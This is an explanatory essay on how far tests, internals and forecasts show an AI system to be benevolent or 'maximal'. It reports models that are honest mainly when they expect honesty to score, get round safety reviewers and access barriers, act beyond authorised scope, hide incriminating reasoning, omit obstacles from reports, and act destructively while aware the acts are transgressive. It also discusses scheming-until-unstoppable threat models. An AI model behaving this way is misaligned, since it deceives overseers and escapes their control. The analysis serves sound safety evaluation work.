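Swapping the belief about what the grader rewarded multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. But when the late version believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise 91 per cent of the time, and a tester who saw only the runs with that belief would have thought it more honest than the early version.

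These versions had no safety training, so released models may behave differently, but the results show that a model can be honest mainly because it expects honesty to score well. Training a model to exploit flaws in grading seems to make this worse. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model, such training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

### What developers report about their models

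Developers publish system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra's conduct with that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Misconduct in tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trying to get round a safety reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Trying to get round a barrier such as an "access denied" error | 64% | 19% |
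| Attacking decoys outside the assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Causing harmful side effects in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |

These are large improvements, and OpenAI built the first two tests after Astra's training had ended. But Apollo Research, which also tested Astra, found that the model was more aware of being tested. The news site Transformer quotes Apollo's conclusion that low rates of misbehaviour therefore "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". OpenAI warns that although Astra didn't attack the decoys, the test used only two, so the result doesn't establish that Astra would respect every limit on its authority.

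Sol behaved better than Astra in a different test. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that, in simulations run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra completed an attack outside its authorised scope 29.2 per cent of the time, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol. Since Astra behaved better than Sol around OpenAI's decoys, neither model surpasses the other in conduct.

The difficulty remained in the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that it performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it showed more signs of evaluation awareness and was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

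Anthropic's Claude models also combine better conduct with more awareness of tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that in 2025 the model challenged its evaluators or refused to answer about 13 per cent of the time. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model recognised them so often (Willison, 2025). According to hugobowne's summary, *Section 4a*, internal evidence indicated that Claude Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29 per cent of audit transcripts. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 improved on most measures of alignment but mentioned evaluation significantly more often than earlier models.

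Evaluation awareness can also make conduct worse, because a model that mistakes the world for a test may do real damage while treating it as part of an exercise. When Anthropic investigated incidents in which Claude had acted on the real internet during cybersecurity exercises, it found that Claude had been reckless and biased in its reasoning, tending to disregard or misread evidence that its surroundings were real. Anthropic considers these cases more serious than the behaviour it had described in earlier system cards, so its tests had made the models look safer than they were. In September 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. It kept that rating for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, and Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

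### Rare failures

As with tests of ability, a clean record doesn't rule out rare failures, even if the system can't detect tests at all. A system that misbehaves in 3 of every 10,000 situations has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 10,000 tests in a row, and a system that misbehaves more often has a smaller chance. This is what statisticians mean when they say, after 10,000 passes, that the failure rate is at most about 3 in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence.

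A rate of 3 in 10,000 would produce 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Testers would need about 3 billion tests without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that a billion uses would produce at most one failure on average.

The tests would also have to be independent, but those that Anthropic withheld for Haiku 4.5 were many similar variants of three basic scenarios. If all the variants of a scenario give the same result, there are effectively only three tests, and passing all three rules out only failure rates above about 63 per cent. Averages also ignore how serious the failures are, and one deliberate overdose in a hospital would be worse than 300,000 curt replies.

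A single observation can refute a claim of perfection. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But harm alone doesn't disprove benevolence, because a kind doctor may harm a patient by giving a drug from a mislabelled bottle. The system must also have had reason to think the act was wrong. Anthropic has such evidence about Claude Mythos 5, which sometimes acts destructively in pursuit of a user's goals. Studies of the model's internal activity indicate that it is aware at the time that these acts are transgressive.

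A system with known faults could still be maximal among existing systems, if every rival had worse ones.

### The evil-god challenge

Philosophers of religion have a similar dispute about what a mixed record shows. In *The evil-god challenge* (2010), Stephen Law asks why it should be significantly more reasonable to believe in an all-powerful, all-knowing god who is wholly good than in one who is wholly evil. Believers usually dismiss the evil god because the world contains too much good, and Law asks why the world's evils don't count just as heavily against the good god. He treats this as a question about evidence, and in *A New Problem of Evil* he asks whether observation can rule such a being out.

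The defences of a good god and an evil god are as symmetrical as the objections to them. A believer may say that a good god permits pain because courage requires it, and someone defending an evil god can likewise say that the god permits friendship because bereavement requires it.

The corresponding hypothesis for a machine is that the system is malevolent but will behave well until nobody can stop it. Until then, it would have the same clean record as a benevolent system, so a clean record is not evidence for one hypothesis over the other. If the record contains bad acts, a defender may say that they served some unseen greater good. A sceptic should reject this excuse, because the same reasoning could explain away every useful act of a malevolent system as serving some unseen greater evil.

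Hendricks replies to Law in *Sceptical theism and the evil-god challenge* (2018). Sceptical theists hold that humans are in no position to judge what reasons a god might have for permitting what we see. If they are right, the good in the world is no argument against an evil god, and Law has given no reason to think that belief in an evil god is unreasonable. This may help a believer who has other grounds for belief. But the same reasoning applied to a machine would mean that its conduct is no evidence of its motives, which is worse for the believer than for the sceptic.

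Peoples, who blogs about theology and philosophy, mentions two other replies. The first is the classical view that badness is only a lack of something, so the greatest being must also be the greatest good. The second, which Peoples prefers, is a moral argument for God's existence. He thinks it would defeat the challenge even if every other argument supported both gods equally. Neither reply appeals to the record, and neither works for machines, because a powerful computer need not be good and nobody thinks morality depends on a computer's existence.

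Better replies are available for machines, because people can experiment on them. A malevolent system waiting for its chance has to recognise the chance when it comes. Suppose testers arrange 500 situations that look like real opportunities to do harm unnoticed, and a malevolent system has a 1 per cent chance of falling for each. Its chance of a clean record is then 0.99 to the power 500, or about 0.7 per cent, so a clean record would multiply the odds of benevolence over malevolence by about 150. But if a malevolent system would recognise every trap, a clean record doesn't change the odds.

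A machine that isn't benevolent is also more likely to be doing whatever scores well than to be malevolent. A belief about the grader was enough to make the late version of o3 break its promise, and it needed no ill will towards its supervisor. A sceptic who finds a patiently scheming machine far-fetched may therefore still want evidence that a machine isn't simply pursuing a high score.

### Evidence that could add to behaviour

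Good conduct is better evidence when it requires a sacrifice and there is no sign that anyone is watching. We learn more about a cashier's honesty if she hands in a £50 note she found on an empty street than if she leaves the till alone under a camera. OpenAI's decoy test required a sacrifice, because Astra solved only 1.3 per cent of the problems legitimately and leaving the decoys alone meant failing nearly all of them. But OpenAI couldn't ensure that there was no sign of a test.

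A simulation of ordinary work comes closer to showing how a model behaves when no one is watching. OpenAI ran Astra on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol. Astra still misbehaved in some cases, for example by using privileged access without clear approval.

Researchers could run a sharper test using the method of Højmark and colleagues. They would use documents to give two copies of a system opposite beliefs about what its grader rewards, then check whether both keep their promises equally often. If so, the copies aren't keeping their promises to get a good score. The result would apply only to the kind of task tested, and only if the documents had changed the system's beliefs.

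Good conduct can be evidence only if somebody sees it, so "unobserved" can only mean that the system has no sign of an observer. That is hard to establish for a system that notices more than its testers do. How much a system sacrifices by behaving well also depends on what it wants. A system that expected to gain power later would be willing to give up a few points in a test now.

Santos-Grueiro's theorem covers only inputs and outputs, so researchers may be able to get round it by studying a system's internal workings. Two systems that act alike in every test may compute their actions differently. Anthropic's researchers found patterns inside Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content and suppressed them during tests. As Transformer reports, the model then mentioned testing less often and in some cases misbehaved more, so recognising tests had been improving its conduct. It still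 behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, which suggests that recognising tests explained only part of its improvement over them. Anthropic suspected a fairly innocent mechanism, in which recognising a test makes the model's ethical principles more salient.

Højmark and colleagues describe later findings of this kind. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, altering the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

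But researchers can find only what they know how to look for, and nobody has identified an internal pattern that amounts to benevolence. Santos-Grueiro considers it an open problem to show that an internal feature corresponds to robust alignment rather than a habit that holds only in tests. Finding no hostile plan is weak evidence of benevolence if the search would probably have missed one. Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming less useful. OpenAI reports that Astra controls its reasoning text better than Sol and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it.

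Knowing how developers trained a system helps testers judge how much its good conduct reveals about its disposition. If the developers rewarded good conduct in situations much like the tests, the system would probably pass whatever its disposition. If it also behaves well in situations unlike any in its training, a general disposition to behave well becomes somewhat more probable. Developers can also test versions saved during training, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3, to find out when a bad tendency appeared.

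But training can't separate two dispositions that earn the same reward at every step. Højmark and colleagues argue that this applies to a system that correctly anticipates its grader, and that penalising its lapses may only teach it more about what the grader checks. More varied training may not help either, because such a system can anticipate the grader in new situations as well. Developers could offer a reward for something they had clearly told the system not to do and see whether it declined, but a system that recognised the offer as a trap would also decline.

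## Forecasts, promises and agreed tests

Many statements about a maximal AGI concern machines that nobody can test yet because nobody has built them. "Such a system exists" is a claim about the present, which we can check by testing the system. "Such a system will probably exist by the end of 2027" is a forecast, and the evidence for it consists of trends, theories about what drives them and the forecaster's record. "I hope there will be such a system" only describes what the speaker wants, which doesn't make the system more probable. A promise to build the system adds an intention, and how credible it is depends on whether the people making it have the means to keep it and have kept earlier promises.

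### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research and quickly become superintelligent. Its forecasters now think something similar may happen in 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive that year unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

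Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on a report by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, but wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7. This is consistent with attributing 80 per cent of one doubling to AI, since 2 to the power 0.8 is about 1.74. The same calculation turns METR's range into about 1.2 to 2.4, so the evidence is compatible with a much smaller effect.

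Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the probability of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November below 4 per cent. The group updated its forecast by keeping the model and discarding the simulated futures that didn't match the new estimate. The median date for a superhuman researcher in the remaining futures was February 2027, and it was later when the futures also had to match an estimate for May 2026. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. But these methods largely project the same recent acceleration, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Lifland and colleagues also couldn't establish why their model had been so wrong about November, which is a reason to be cautious about its predictions for next year.

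The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers the same evidence in *Quickly, There's No Time* and puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 not far below 50 per cent. He points out that when growth is exponential, small changes in how fast it accelerates can move the date a great deal.

The group's dates have moved both later and earlier. In December 2025 it postponed its date for superintelligence to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved one forecaster's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead barely changed their dates and felt somewhat more confident in them (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Revisions in both directions show that the forecasters are at least responding to evidence, but dates that move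 by years within months can't be very precise.

### Why a near-certain forecast is not an observation

A forecast, however reliable, can't show that a maximal artificial general intelligence already exists. Astronomers can predict the next total solar eclipse with near certainty, but nobody can photograph it yet. A sceptic might reasonably trust a very good forecast more than a single badly run test, but a system has to exist before anyone can give it a new task, look for its weaknesses or compare it with a rival. When the forecast date arrives, somebody still has to check whether the system is there.

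That check would be awkward for the superhuman researcher, because the definition depends on what a company would prefer in a hypothetical situation, and no company is likely to dismiss all its researchers to find out. A practical substitute would be to give an all-machine team and an all-human team the same research project and budget, and compare the results.

Even if the forecast comes true, the resulting system won't be maximal in any ambitious sense, because being better than top experts at virtually all tasks is only a comparison with humans. Lifland and colleagues care about a superhuman researcher largely because it could build better successors, so if they are right, the first one may be surpassed very quickly. They also think companies are not on track to align such a system, so their forecast doesn't support expecting a benevolent one.

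### Forecasts that can fail and hopes that cannot

A common way to score a forecast is to take the forecast probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. Lower scores are better. Suppose one person gives a 65 per cent probability that AI will beat the top experts before 2028, and another gives 35 per cent. If it does, the first person scores about 0.12 and the second about 0.42. If it doesn't, the scores swap. It takes many such events to show which of them is the better forecaster.

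People can score a forecast only if they can agree on what happened. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so somebody should decide now what would count as one. Otherwise, if the forecast fails in 2027, a defender could excuse it by calling almost any delay a slowdown.

*2025 in AI predictions*, a review of forecasts with deadlines, shows how a clear definition makes a forecast easier to judge. Victor Taelin offered to bet up to 100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, meaning an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could. That is a narrow idea of AGI, but it allowed the reviewers to mark the forecast false. Elon Musk had predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by then. The reviewers marked this "mostly false" and noted that AI's uneven abilities made it hard to judge.

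By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five forecasts and found only one correct, the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Five is a tiny sample, and the site picks the most publicized predictions, which may well be less accurate than average.

The hope that a benevolent machine greater than all others will exist one day has no date, so no number of years without such a machine could prove it wrong. A promise can become just as untestable if the people who made it keep moving the date or changing what they promised. Several months before the release of Astra, OpenAI's Greg Brockman described himself as "70 to 80% there" on AGI, according to R&D World. Without a scale, nobody can tell what the missing 20 or 30 per cent consists of. He also expected that within a couple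 of years there would be an AGI that could do almost any intellectual task on a computer, which is definite enough to check.

Gary Marcus complains in the same article that he has heard "next year" for a quarter of a century. That is a good reason to discount the promises but only weak evidence that the machines will fail, because people who always expect success too early can still be right eventually.

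### Results from unreleased models

Some evidence falls between forecast and observation, such as when a developer announces a result and attributes it to a model that outsiders can't use. If the result is a machine-checked proof, we know that the theorem is true, but we can't tell from the proof alone what produced it. The same proof could have come from one model or several, with different harnesses, amounts of computing power and levels of human help, if any.

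The Navier–Stokes proof came from an internal OpenAI model, as AGI Society stressed, so it is evidence of what OpenAI can build, not of what Astra can do. It also counts against calling Astra a maximum among existing systems, because the internal model was better at one important task. Astra could still be maximal in the weaker sense if it was better than the internal model at something else, but outsiders couldn't check whether it was.

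It can be just as hard to tell how much people contributed. In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz credits the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, to both Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge. Anthropic later used Claude to shorten the formal proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Checking every line of either version would not show whether Alpöge supplied the main idea, sorted through many failed attempts or only posed the question.

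Nor does one proof reveal what else the model can do, since a machine's abilities may not go together as a person's do.

Outsiders could learn more without a public release. The developer could first publish a digital fingerprint of the model's files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. Independent testers could then visit, set new problems, watch the model work and record any human help. If they asked the model to prove a theorem and a month later asked it to draft a lease, a matching fingerprint would show that they had tested the same model both times. They would also need to record the harness, which can change while the model stays the same.

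### Agreeing on the terms

Even with better access, people who mean different things by AGI could accept every fact about Astra and still disagree about whether it is AGI. In Musser's article on the term's shifting meaning, Agüera y Arcas counts even the first large language models as AGI, while the AI researcher Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to read the whole internet. To settle their dispute, they would have to agree on a definition in advance, choose a judge, and each name a result that would make them concede.

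In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) offers a framework for the first of these steps. The framework uses five criteria to rate how well a definition could settle a public dispute. It also covers who wrote the definition, who gains from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can verify this and who may change it. Aguilera Briones argues that a definition is less suitable as a public standard if its author profits from it, but not that this makes the definition false.

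As a trial, Aguilera Briones took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and judged it by six approaches:

| What the approach looks at | Verdict on the claim |
| --- | --- |
| Performance on tasks | supported |
| Place on a scale of capabilities | not supported |
| Profile on psychological tests | not supported |
| Efficiency in learning new skills | not supported |
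| Replacement of human workers | undecided without evidence from the labour market |
| Nothing, because it rejects the question | no yes-or-no answer |

The verdicts are based on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so some may be out of date. For example, the best competition entry in 2025 solved 24 per cent of the hidden puzzles on an ARC test, and models have since scored near the top of the ARC tests. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and acknowledges that others still need to try the framework independently.

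Aguilera Briones thinks more evidence about capability won't end the disagreement by itself, because the definitions measure different things and reflect different values. This seems right, but some disputes can still be settled. Two people can agree to use one definition for a particular bet without agreeing that it's what the term really means.

Asking the same questions about a claim that a system is maximal would quickly show whether the claimant had specified the tasks and conditions. A sceptic could add a question about the rivals. But the framework is for judging definitions, so a good rating would show only that people could use the definition to settle the claim, not that any system satisfied it.

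### The ten Marcus–Brundage tasks

In December 2024 Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage made a bet that has most of what a decidable dispute needs. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks for AI:

1. follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and summarise it accurately;
2. answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text;
3. write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts;
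4. learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it;
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
6. write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language;
7. write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction;
8. write Oscar-calibre screenplays;
9. make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries;
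10. turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

For tasks 7 to 9, the system must work with little or no human help. A later clarification of the tenth task requires success on each of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027. Judges acceptable to both men will decide, and they may take months to do so. A task counts if it is feasible with modest resources, such as a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has done it. The two men allow some tailoring to each task, but not ten completely separate systems.

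Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000. At those odds, someone in Brundage's place who was betting only for money would need to be about 91 per cent sure of winning. In early 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17 per cent chance. Both men have pledged to donate their stakes to charity whoever wins, so the result affects only who chooses the charities.

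On 3 September 2026, Marcus wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the ten. Three days later he thought Astra might meet one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada de la AGI*. He is a party to the bet, so his count doesn't settle how many have been met.

Some recent results bear on particular tasks. Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that a system can learn unfamiliar games, but those games are much simpler than most commercial ones. AI systems have written many proofs that computers can check, but the tenth task requires success on proofs that the system didn't choose. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis may be a great enough achievement for the ninth task, but the judges would have to decide whether mathematics counts as science and whether Alpöge's part was small enough. Mowshowitz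 reports in *AI #191* that, in October 2026, 58 per cent of Anthropic's staff expected Claude to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2027. This is a forecast by people with an interest in the answer, so it can't count towards the eight.

The book and screenplay tasks look hardest at present. Mowshowitz wrote in late November that AI was still remarkably bad at writing. If AI fails both, it must complete all the other eight tasks, including the scientific discovery, for Brundage to win.

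Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The threshold of eight successes supports this, because a system that did the first six tasks perfectly would still need two of the last four, and hardly any human could write a prize-winning book and also make a great discovery. Eight successes would be strong evidence of general ability, as both men agree, but seven wouldn't show that a system lacked it, so Marcus could win the bet without being right about AGI.

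Eight successes wouldn't show that a system is maximal either, because several systems might pass and one of them might write better books than the rest. The list also leaves out physical tasks and any test of benevolence.

### The OpenAI–Microsoft panel

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Verification mattered because money depended on the result. *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO* (Jacobs, March 2026) still described terms at the two companies as depending on whether AGI had been achieved.

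A panel is better than letting the seller decide. But the announcement named neither the experts nor the test they would apply, so outsiders couldn't tell in advance what result would lead to a yes. The panel's verdict could settle a contract but leave the scientific question open, because someone who rejected the panel's definition would have no reason to accept the verdict.

The panel's question was also whether an OpenAI system had crossed a threshold. The answer could have been yes even if a rival company had a better system. To support a claim that the system was maximal, the panel would also have needed access to rivals' systems, including unreleased ones.

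### What a bet on "maximal" would need

Two people could bet on whether a system will be maximal among all the systems that ten named companies have on 31 December 2027. They would have to name the system beforehand, because any finite group of systems has at least one that is unsurpassed, and the believer could otherwise win without knowing which one. They would also need a minimum standard on every task, so that a poor system couldn't qualify by being best at one odd thing. The judges would write the tasks after the companies had finished their systems. The believer would concede if a rival did at least as well on every task and better on at least one, or if the named system fell below the standard on any task. Otherwise the sceptic would concede that the system was maximal, but only among those companies' systems, on those tasks and at that date.

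If the bet were about all possible systems, the believer would still have to concede if a better system appeared, but the sceptic would have to concede only if the system being tested reached a proved upper bound on every task.
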